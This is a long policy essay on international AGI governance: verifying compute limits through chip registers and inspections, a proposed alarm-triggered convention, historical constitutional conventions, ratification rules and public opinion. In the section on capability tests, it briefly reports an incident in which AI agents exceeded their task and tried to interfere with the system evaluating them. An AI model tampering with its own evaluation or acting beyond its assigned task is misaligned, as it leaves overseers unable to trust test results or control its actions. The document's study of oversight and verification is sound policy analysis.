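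That arithmetic may be a fair measure of how many moral views a government takes into account, but we can learn little from it about whether people have consented to be governed. Nigerians would have no seat on the board of Intelsat for AGI unless their government could afford a large enough stake, and they would have to trust the members' promises.

MacAskill has since become less sure that an international project is desirable. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. A muted explosion would give rivals time to catch up, so the first project to build AGI would probably remain one power among several.

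## Checking that members comply

Members of any such institution will want evidence that the others are keeping the rules. Governments can detect a nuclear test from abroad but not the training of a dangerous AI model, so most proposals start with the chips used for training.

### What inspectors have to see

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, break the problem into four claims that a government would have to prove:

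- It has described its large AI projects truthfully.
- Those projects obey the rules.
- The data centres it has declared are doing no other large-scale AI work.
- It has no large data centres, or big scattered collections of chips, that it hasn't declared.

A government that wants to cheat will lie about whichever claim inspectors check least well, so the weakest check determines its chance of being caught. Suppose inspectors would expose a lie about any of the first three claims 90 per cent of the time, but would find a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time. The overall chance of detection is then about 30 per cent, slightly too low to deter cheating in the Blue and Green example.

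Baker and colleagues prefer to count computation rather than track electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms, which take up too little space. They consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Checks at that scale would leave universities and small companies alone, but they could miss a dangerous model already trained and running on a few machines. Inspectors might also confirm that training a model took fewer operations than the limit without learning whether the model was safe.

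### The main methods and the secrets they expose

| Method | What it can show | How mature it is | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns the chips | Feasible for new chips; incomplete for those already sold | Purchases and stocks |
| Declared data centres | Where the chips are and what they are for | Large sites are easy to find; no international reporting system exists | Locations and, if owners report use, models and methods |
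| On-site inspection | Whether a site does what its owner says | Long practice with nuclear and chemical plants; tests for AI are unfinished | Almost anything in the building |
| Hardware that reports its own use | What each chip has computed | Early versions exist, but not secure enough for a treaty | Models and data, if the security fails |
| Intelligence gathering | Hidden projects and false reports | Long established | Secrets unrelated to the agreement |
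| Whistleblower protection | Hidden projects and false reports | Ready to set up; effect uncertain | Whatever the employee knows |

New chips are the easiest to track because their production depends on a few companies. These include TSMC, ASML and the only three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. Belfield would first register each chip under a unique identity and then add random audits.

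Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch has identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large buildings.

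A register would reveal little about how anyone's AI works. It could help a rival choose targets, and the same risk gave Stalin a good reason to keep inspectors out in 1946. But Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union later told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Establishing what a data centre does is much harder. A full declaration would cover the models, the data and the training code, which are the industry's most valuable secrets. Some methods require less disclosure. In one that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to chips at random. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor doesn't learn what it is computing.

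Inspectors inside the building could find out far more. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that gives inspectors continuous access, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic. Inspectors would also rerun declared work to check whether the results matched, and could have the power cut off if doubts remained. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be technically sufficient, but leave aside whether companies and governments would accept it.

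Secrecy is the main obstacle to checking that members comply. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that AI worsens the dilemma Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Better analytical software helps inspectors detect violations, but it also helps them infer things they were never supposed to learn. If the two sides restrict access to prevent this, some doubt about compliance remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use it to demand more inspection.

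Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing cluster that both sides have secured. It would run the inspectors' tests on a company's model and release only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". The design is plausible, but researchers still have to develop reliable ways of detecting false code and data before it can work.

Security features built into chips could also help to verify how the chips are used. One, called secure boot, is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. Another, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing each other the data. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have introduced or announced versions, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used some of this technology to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect today's versions to be hackable, and each government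 would also have to trust whoever made the chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes three of the tools a treaty would need most as still needing research: on-chip metering, proof of what a training run involved, and hardware off-switches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a separate device to record traffic between chips, which would require less trust in the chips themselves. However, the design is only schematic, and the device would not help find undeclared chips.

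Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers need no new technology, and they could provide evidence on all four claims. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only long after the treaty took effect, and a delay like that would be far too long for AI. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Narrow, confidential reporting channels would limit the loss of trade secrets. Evidence from spies is harder to use in an agreement, since other members can't easily check it.

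Most of the methods that are ready now show who has chips and where, while methods for showing what the chips are doing need more work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, similarly concludes that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will require further research and testing.

### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

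Forethought's draft treaty for an international AGI project, written by MacAskill, regulates training runs above 10²⁷ operations. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, would perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days if it achieved 40 per cent of that speed in practice. A run of 10²⁷ operations would therefore need about 290,000 such chips for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁶ would need about 29,000. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, the larger run would draw about 290 megawatts, so inspectors could hardly overlook the data centre.

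However, capability would stay fixed only if the threshold fell as fast as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, while the MIRI draft treaty is based on an estimate of threefold.

| Time since the treaty began | Threshold at sixfold a year | Chips for 100 days | Threshold at threefold a year | Chips for 100 days |
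|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 10²⁷ | 290,000 |
| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 48,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 96,000 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 8,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 |

After a little under two years at the faster rate, or about three at the slower rate, the number of chips falls below the 10,000 or so that satellites reliably find. Better chips would shorten both periods. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so after two years of sixfold annual gains the treaty would have to cover training runs not much larger than GPT-4's.

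Progress may have sped up since those estimates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model that hasn't yet gone through the later stages of training predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so this doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times faster, but it makes the older trend a risky basis for a treaty.

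In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. MacAskill's threshold would have missed all of these models by at least a factor of ten.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. A reply in the same forum discussion pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more, and considered a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them, Fable 5.0. That would still be below MacAskill's threshold.

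MacAskill's draft lets the project change the threshold as algorithms improve, and it is meant to control AGI, not every model on sale in 2026. But the project could choose the right threshold only if it knew how efficient the best training methods were, which companies usually keep secret. Kaplan says that public estimates of the computation behind Claude have typically been too high, so a regulator who relied on them would have set the threshold too high.

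Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls. Small data centres look like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to check. Monitoring declared chips becomes more expensive but not fundamentally harder. If governments reliably tracked all new chips, they would have to search only for those that existed when the agreement began. This is a good reason to start a register even before anyone agrees on what to limit. Stockpiled chips may become uncompetitive, as Belfield expects, but as algorithms improve they could still be enough to build systems that reach a fixed level of danger.

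### What could replace or supplement compute

A treaty could instead limit what a model can do. Capability tests would address the danger directly and could catch a powerful model that needed little computation. But as Belfield notes, people often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. Models may also tamper with the tests. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

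Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. Since better algorithms reduce loss just as extra chips do, a limit on loss should last longer than a compute threshold. But pretraining loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's worry that a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

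An intelligence explosion would depend on AI doing AI research, so a treaty could limit that research, as MacAskill's draft would for large models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so a rival government would have little reason to accept it. Still, a rise that steep should show up even in a crude measure.

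The computing power that a company uses for research may be easier to audit. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log all their chips' work and publish the totals by purpose. In their illustration, a company that isn't holding back uses 66 per cent of its computing power to make AI more capable, while one that is holding back uses 20 per cent for this and 51 per cent to serve customers. Dean and Larsen concede that basic logging would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. An error of that size could not hide the difference between 66 and 20 per cent. Auditors would still have to judge which research makes AI more capable, as some safety research does.

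Inspectors could also work inside the laboratories, where they might see a new algorithm before anyone used it in a large training run. Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Wagman objects that this solves the problem within a company but not between rival countries. China would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by Anthropic, and if China chose them instead, they would learn the secrets that the United States most wants to protect.

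### Whether a pact can work without trust

Wagman nevertheless thinks the United States and China could make a pact without trusting each other. Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task force, which sets international standards against money laundering, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that each side complies out of self-interest. The two governments would agree on warning signs rather than a permanent speed limit. These could be signs such as a rapid rise in the research that AI does by itself or an unusual increase in chip use, and the governments would decide together in advance what to slow or pause when they appeared.

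This reasoning about incentives is sound, but it requires each government to see the warning signs in the other country. Outsiders may be able to see an increase in chip use, but only people inside the company, or a government with spies there, can see what share of the research AI performs.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about what outsiders could see. In 2024 they argued that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, conditions under which verification has worked in the past. The separation now looks doubtful, because Anthropic sells Claude to customers and also uses it for AI research. A commercial data centre could therefore be part of the project that inspectors were looking for.

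Sceptics fear that better software will make cheating undetectable. If a few thousand chips are enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors may never find them all, and better algorithms would reduce the number needed. backslashN wonders whether there is already enough unmonitored computing power to train such a model. Another participant in the same discussion concludes only that covert projects are easier than planners had assumed, so a pause cannot last as long.

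Baker and colleagues also doubt that verification could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They would use it to watch the most advanced models, so that governments could understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production and perhaps large experiments with algorithms, though this would have considerable downsides.

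The evidence favors this more modest aim. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though Claude has needed less of it than outsiders thought. A developer with 300,000 chips can usually make better use of a new algorithm than a secret project with 3,000. A small secret project will probably stay behind monitored developers if they keep advancing, but a ban would halt them and give the project time to overtake them. Progress in software therefore threatens a long ban more than it threatens a licensing system that lets supervised development continue.

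Daley considers an agreement that would demand less than either. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size, and a joint secretariat would check the records. Both could keep developing AI, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing. Daley acknowledges that a leader who expected to gain a lasting monopoly would have no reason to join.

Governments would also have to decide how much doubt about compliance they could accept, which is a political question as well as a technical one. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty the two countries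 signed later that year left out underground tests. Governments did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has still not come into force. An AI treaty on the same pattern would cover the largest training runs and leave out research on algorithms, even though that research steadily reduces the computation a dangerous model needs.

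## Calling a convention and getting its text ratified

Governments that could agree on inspections would still need an occasion to negotiate, and in a race they may not see the need for one until it is nearly too late. William MacAskill proposes arranging the talks in advance and starting them when an alarm is triggered. He presents the idea as unfinished work in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* lists under January 2026.

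### An alarm and a one-month pause

Under MacAskill's plan, governments would first define a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide when AI had crossed it, guided by measures of AI capability, AI investment and the wider economy. The United States would promise beforehand to pause frontier AI development for a month once the panel declared that AI had crossed the threshold, and would host a convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did nothing aggressive, such as stealing American models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The delegates could give their views, but MacAskill expects the United States would still make the decisions.

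The threshold has to come late enough that politicians can see an explosion is close and AI can help the negotiators. It also has to come before one country is far stronger than the rest, while other countries can still threaten to withhold equipment, steal the technology or retaliate with nuclear weapons. Those threats would give the other delegations most of their influence.

The convention would draft several treaties at once. They would cover limits on AI and who may have superintelligence, as well as new weapons, the resources of space and the oceans, and what rights, if any, digital beings should have. They would also cover how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and how people can keep any economic power once machines can do their jobs. MacAskill would address these subjects together because he expects them to become urgent at the same time and to affect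 one another.

One objection he considers is that a country in the lead has little reason to stop. He replies that the country would lose little by pausing for a month if its lead is longer than that, and that pausing makes theft, a cut-off of supplies or a pre-emptive attack less likely. He also thinks leaders will be uneasy about an upheaval in which they could lose their own positions. These are reasonable replies for a short pause, but if a month turned out to be too short, each extension would use up more of the lead.

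Another objection is that the treaties would be worthless if the United States soon became strong enough to ignore them. MacAskill answers that the United States might keep its word anyway, or that the convention could require further development of the technology to go through an international project. Only the second answer deals with the commitment problem, because it changes who controls the technology. Including that requirement would also make the month's agenda much harder to complete.

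The plan works best if AI progress speeds up over months or a few years, which MacAskill considers most likely. If the speed-up took only days, the convention would meet too late, although a pause agreed beforehand could start at once. Rivals could use the month to steal models, but he is betting that they would rather have a seat at the convention. The alternative he takes most seriously is to regulate now. He prefers to wait for better information and AI assistance, and he hopes that planning a convention would encourage people to draft rules early.

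### Testing the alarm on late 2026

Events in late 2026 show how hard the panel's job would be. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

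MacAskill doesn't say how large a speed-up should trigger the alarm, but suppose the panel had chosen a doubling. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's benchmark estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the panel counted only that part, the estimate would fall to roughly 1.7. Panel members could therefore have accepted every number and still disagreed about whether AI had crossed the threshold.

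Anthropic's own statements were no clearer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress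 and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Google DeepMind disagreed, at least about its own work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its progress, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But by late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

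A panel could probably have agreed that at least one company had sped up a good deal, but I would be surprised if the panel had agreed that an intelligence explosion had begun.

The panel would also have lacked evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and METR's staff thought much of that material could plausibly be read in several ways. Companies would have more reason to hide evidence if a finding could halt the whole industry for a month. The panel could also be too slow, because if technology were advancing ten times as fast as usual, about two years' worth of normal progress would happen during an eleven-week investigation.

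Governments could make the alarm more workable by giving the panel a legal right to see internal data and by deciding beforehand how sure it must be. If missing the start of an explosion is nine times as bad as a needless pause, the panel should sound the alarm once it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an explosion has begun. The evidence of November 2026 might well have met that threshold. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026). That panel has the expertise for this role but would need a broader mandate.

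Even a unanimous panel would have needed a government willing to act. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Trump, while in China, said the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. That statement is hard to reconcile with his talk of joint guardrails, and it falls far short of a promise to pause in advance.

### How five conventions ended

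Past conventions show what happens after the delegates arrive.

| Convention | Who wrote the text | How they adopted it | What ratification required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 1787 | 55 delegates from twelve states | Majority of states, with one vote each | Conventions in nine of thirteen states | Ninth state ratified in 1788, the last in 1790 |
| San Francisco, 1945 | Four great powers, then 50 governments | Two thirds of delegations | The five permanent Security Council members and most other signatories | In force after four months |
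| European Convention, 2002–03 | 105 members, mostly politicians; governments then revised the text | Consensus | All 25 member states | French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005 |
| Iceland, 2011 | 25 citizens | Unanimous vote | Two successive parliaments, with an election in between | Parliament never adopted it |
| Chile, 2021–22 | 155 elected members | Two thirds for each article | Majority in a referendum | 62 per cent voted no |

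The Philadelphia delegates got their constitution ratified partly by changing the rules for ratification. Congress had asked them only to revise the Articles of Confederation. Any revision needed the approval of all thirteen state legislatures, and Rhode Island had refused to attend the convention. The delegates decided that the new constitution would take effect once nine states accepted it, and only among those states. They also sent it to specially elected state conventions, so the legislatures that stood to lose power couldn't block it.

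In *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI*, Guerreschi proposes a convention on AI modelled on the one in Philadelphia. Five states called for that convention when they met at Annapolis in 1786, so he would start with five to seven diverse countries and use them to attract dozens more. But the five states included Virginia, Pennsylvania and New York, without which the union could hardly have worked. Seven countries that did not include the United States or China would find it much harder to attract others. Guerreschi also writes, mistakenly, that the state legislatures ratified the Constitution.

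MacAskill also admires the Philadelphia convention. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, he used it as an example of locking in a way of making decisions that leaves room for experiment, rather than locking in an outcome.

The San Francisco conference, which produced the UN Charter in 1945, is closer to MacAskill's plan for AI. Countries generally had to declare war on Germany or Japan by March 1945 to be invited, and Turkey and Egypt did so days before the deadline. An entry condition can therefore work well when it is easy to meet. MacAskill exaggerates when he says the United States wrote almost the whole Charter. American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials had negotiated a draft in 1944, and Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the veto at Yalta. Many smaller countries disliked the veto, and Australia proposed to narrow it. The American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy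 of the Charter in front of the delegates to show what would happen if they insisted on changing the veto. Australia's amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions.

The San Francisco conference lasted two months, after the great powers had spent much of the previous year on the draft. The Philadelphia convention took nearly four months. Delegates could not write a set of treaties on AI, space and new weapons in one month unless most of the text already existed, so the early drafting that MacAskill hopes for is essential.

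The European constitution failed because every member state had to ratify it. Spain's voters approved it by a large majority, but 55 per cent of voters in France and 62 per cent in the Netherlands rejected it. Governments then moved most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty, which they ratified mainly through their parliaments. Irish voters rejected the treaty in 2008 and approved it the next year, after Ireland had won some assurances. This saved most of the reforms, but many people concluded that their governments would not accept a "no" vote.

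After its banking collapse of 2008, Iceland tried to keep politicians out of drafting a new constitution. About 950 people, most of them picked at random, discussed the country's values, and voters then chose 25 citizens to write the text. The 25 posted drafts online, took suggestions from the public and finished in four months. In an advisory referendum in 2012, two thirds of voters wanted the citizens' text to be the basis of a new constitution. But only parliament could adopt it, and many members had no stake in a text they had not written.

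Chile's convention had the opposite problem. It had a clear mandate, since 78 per cent of voters had asked for a new constitution. Each article needed a two-thirds majority, but parties of the right had won less than a third of the seats, so the majority didn't have to compromise with them. Turnout was about 43 per cent when Chileans elected the convention and about 86 per cent when they rejected its text in a compulsory vote. A supermajority among the drafters is a poor guide to whether a text will be ratified if the drafters differ a lot from the people who vote on it.

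### Great powers or citizens as drafters

A text written by the great powers has the best chance of binding them, but it gives everyone else a reason to resent it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose giving ordinary people a part through a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and governments.

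Landemore and Tang see the race as a stag hunt, and think the trust needed to cooperate requires both verification and a witness all sides believe. Like Wagman, they doubt that evaluators hired by AI companies could reassure a rival government.

They are right about the evaluators, but a citizens' assembly might not be able to replace them, since its members would have to rely on experts to learn what was happening inside a data centre. The Chinese government would also have to let Chinese members speak freely and accept an idea that comes partly from a Taiwanese official.

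Landemore set out a timetable a month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology and what it should never do. This could produce a draft "global constitution for AI" within months. People would then discuss the draft online, with AI systems facilitating. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could ratify, amend or replace the text. The result would have about as much force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

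Several tests suggest that parts of this are feasible:

- In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas it was less biased than the model trained on the company's own principles.
- In 2022 Meta and Stanford ran small online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries.
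- In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week.

The last of these was a very large survey rather than a deliberation, because its participants never heard one another. The best controlled evidence on AI as a mediator comes from experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Science* in 2024. A language model read each group's opinions on a divisive question, drafted a common statement and revised it after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. That advantage is modest, but a model can work with thousands of groups at once.

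None of these experiments produced rules that a government had to obey. The mediator may also distort what people tell it. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average person. She proposes having several models debate and people check the result, but concedes that a few companies would still control all the models.

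The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the heavy emphasis on random selection and deliberation, and calls for more attention to lasting publics and how they shape what people do together. The lack of a lasting public seems to be where Iceland's experiment went wrong. The 25 drafters disbanded, and no party strong enough to pass their text needed to support it to win votes.

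Citizens could still do better than diplomats at judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to this work. Such judgments don't ordinarily require diagnosing an urgent technical incident, so an assembly could decide years ahead how likely an intelligence explosion must be to justify a pause, and leave experts to estimate the likelihood. Governments could ignore the assembly's answer, but they would find it harder to claim that the public had never considered the question.

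### When a text takes effect, and what to do about holdouts

A clause in the text determines how many governments must ratify it before it binds anyone. A badly designed clause can keep a treaty from taking effect even after most countries have ratified it, as has happened with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. That treaty requires ratification by 44 named states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Nearly 180 countries have ratified it, but nine of the 44 have not. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

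The drafters had good reason to list these states, since a test ban would achieve little without the countries able to test. But requiring all 44 to ratify can make success unlikely even when each state is likely to ratify. If each had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 doing so would be only 41 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it would be 10 per cent. The Philadelphia convention required only nine of the thirteen states to ratify. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance, at least nine would ratify about 90 per cent of the time, but all thirteen would do so only about 5 per cent of the time.

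A treaty on AI could not simply copy the US Constitution's rule that ratification by any nine states was enough, because nine small countries could bring the treaty into force while the United States and China went on racing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a better model. It required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other countries, and it took effect less than two years after opening for signature. France and China didn't join until 1992. For AI, the required countries would be those that train frontier models and perhaps those that make the chips. If six named countries each had an independent 90 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all six would ratify is only 53 per cent, so the drafters should not add a seventh for prestige.

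Countries that want to start sooner don't have to wait for everyone to ratify. The 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons from Latin America required every country in the region to ratify before it took effect, but let each government waive that condition for itself. The treaty took effect for some of them in 1969, and the last, Cuba, joined in 2002. Governments can also build the systems for verifying a treaty before it takes effect. The nuclear test ban treaty has never come into force, but its monitoring network has about 300 working stations and detected all six North Korean tests. Countries joining an AI treaty could likewise register chips and train inspectors before it takes effect.

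Pressure can bring in holdouts. In May 1790 the US Senate passed a bill to ban trade with Rhode Island, which ratified the constitution less than two weeks later, by 34 votes to 32. A large economy with its own chip industry would be much harder to pressure, and benefits like those MacAskill would offer non-members might work better. Governments could also ratify on condition that their limits lapse if a holdout exceeds them. That would protect them from being left behind, but it would let a single holdout restart the race.

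### What voters and senators would accept

Scholars often assume that the public would never accept a world government. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) tested this by surveying 42,469 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021, including a small American pilot. They randomly assigned people different descriptions of a world government and asked how strongly they supported or opposed it. The "democratic" version would represent people through free and fair elections or other forms of participation. The "global issues" version would have the right and power to deal with problems such as climate change, poverty and peace, and would leave everything else to national governments.

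| Description | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and global issues | 69% | 72% |

Majorities in 16 of the 17 countries supported the democratic version limited to global issues. In China, 71 per cent supported it, though more than half of those supporters did so only "somewhat". The United States was the exception, with 55 per cent against this version and 70 per cent against a world government described without details. Support also tended to be lower in richer, freer and more powerful countries, whose consent a world body would need most.

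The American result is uncertain. Nearly a third of the 1,063 Americans surveyed skipped the question, which left about 180 answers for each description and a margin of error of roughly 7 points. Opinion on the most popular version may therefore have been evenly divided. Ghassim and Pauli also note that majorities of Americans have supported "global democracy" in other surveys.

Support elsewhere may weaken once people see the details. The survey didn't mention taxes, armed inspectors or foreign judges, and Chileans who wanted a new constitution in principle later rejected an actual one. The survey also didn't ask about AI. American polls on AI are more encouraging for a narrow treaty. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI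 Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites another in which 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. An American politician would therefore find it easier to defend an agreement to slow AI than anything called a world government.

Even a treaty with public support needs the approval of two thirds of the US senators present. When all 100 vote, 34 can block it, and the 34 from the least populous states represent about 7 per cent of Americans. The Senate approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2. In the final vote on the Treaty of Versailles in 1920, senators favoured it by 49 to 35, but this fell short of two thirds and kept the United States out of the League of Nations. In 1999 the test ban treaty got only 48 votes, with 51 against.

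A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties by asking both houses of Congress for ordinary majorities, as presidents have done for major trade agreements, or by making a political promise that needs no vote. Both are easier to obtain, but a successor can abandon the promise on the first day in office. Neither would be enough for a world constitution that made laws for Americans directly, which would probably require an amendment to the US Constitution.

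## Writing down the powers and organs of a world body

The drafters of a world constitution have to decide what the new body may do before any parliament can vote on the text. World federalists have argued since the 1940s about whether it should only prevent war or also pursue justice and welfare. The historian Joseph Baratta calls the first kind of plan minimalist and the second maximalist in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*. A minimalist body today would probably also control dangerous technology, but would leave wages, schools and migration to national governments.

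### The choice between a narrow and a broad mandate

Grenville Clark, an American lawyer who advised the secretary of war during the Second World War, wanted a narrow mandate because he thought governments would give up powers only if they knew exactly which ones. He feared that unless they agreed on a well-defined list, no authority strong enough to keep the peace would emerge in his time (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, *A History of Global Governance*, 2020). Many American politicians agreed. A 1949 House of Representatives resolution with 111 co-sponsors called for a world federation with "definite and limited powers adequate to preserve peace".

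Members of a narrow body don't have to agree about justice. In 1949 the American and Soviet governments disagreed about property, religion and elections, but neither wanted a nuclear war. A faction would also gain less by capturing a narrow body. If it took over an inspection agency, it could harass its rivals' laboratories. If it took over a government with power over money, migration and schools, it could control people's lives.

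The case for a broad mandate starts from a claim in the preamble to the Chicago draft constitution of 1948 that "peace and justice stand or fall together". An authority that disarms everyone also protects the borders and fortunes that exist when it starts work. People with a serious grievance lose the option of fighting and get nothing in return, so the authority may have to suppress them by force. Poor countries would also have little reason to join. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a narrow agreement, promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology.

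This argument is stronger for AI, because an agency that let a company in California build superintelligence but refused a company in Lagos would be making economic policy, even if its charter described its role differently.

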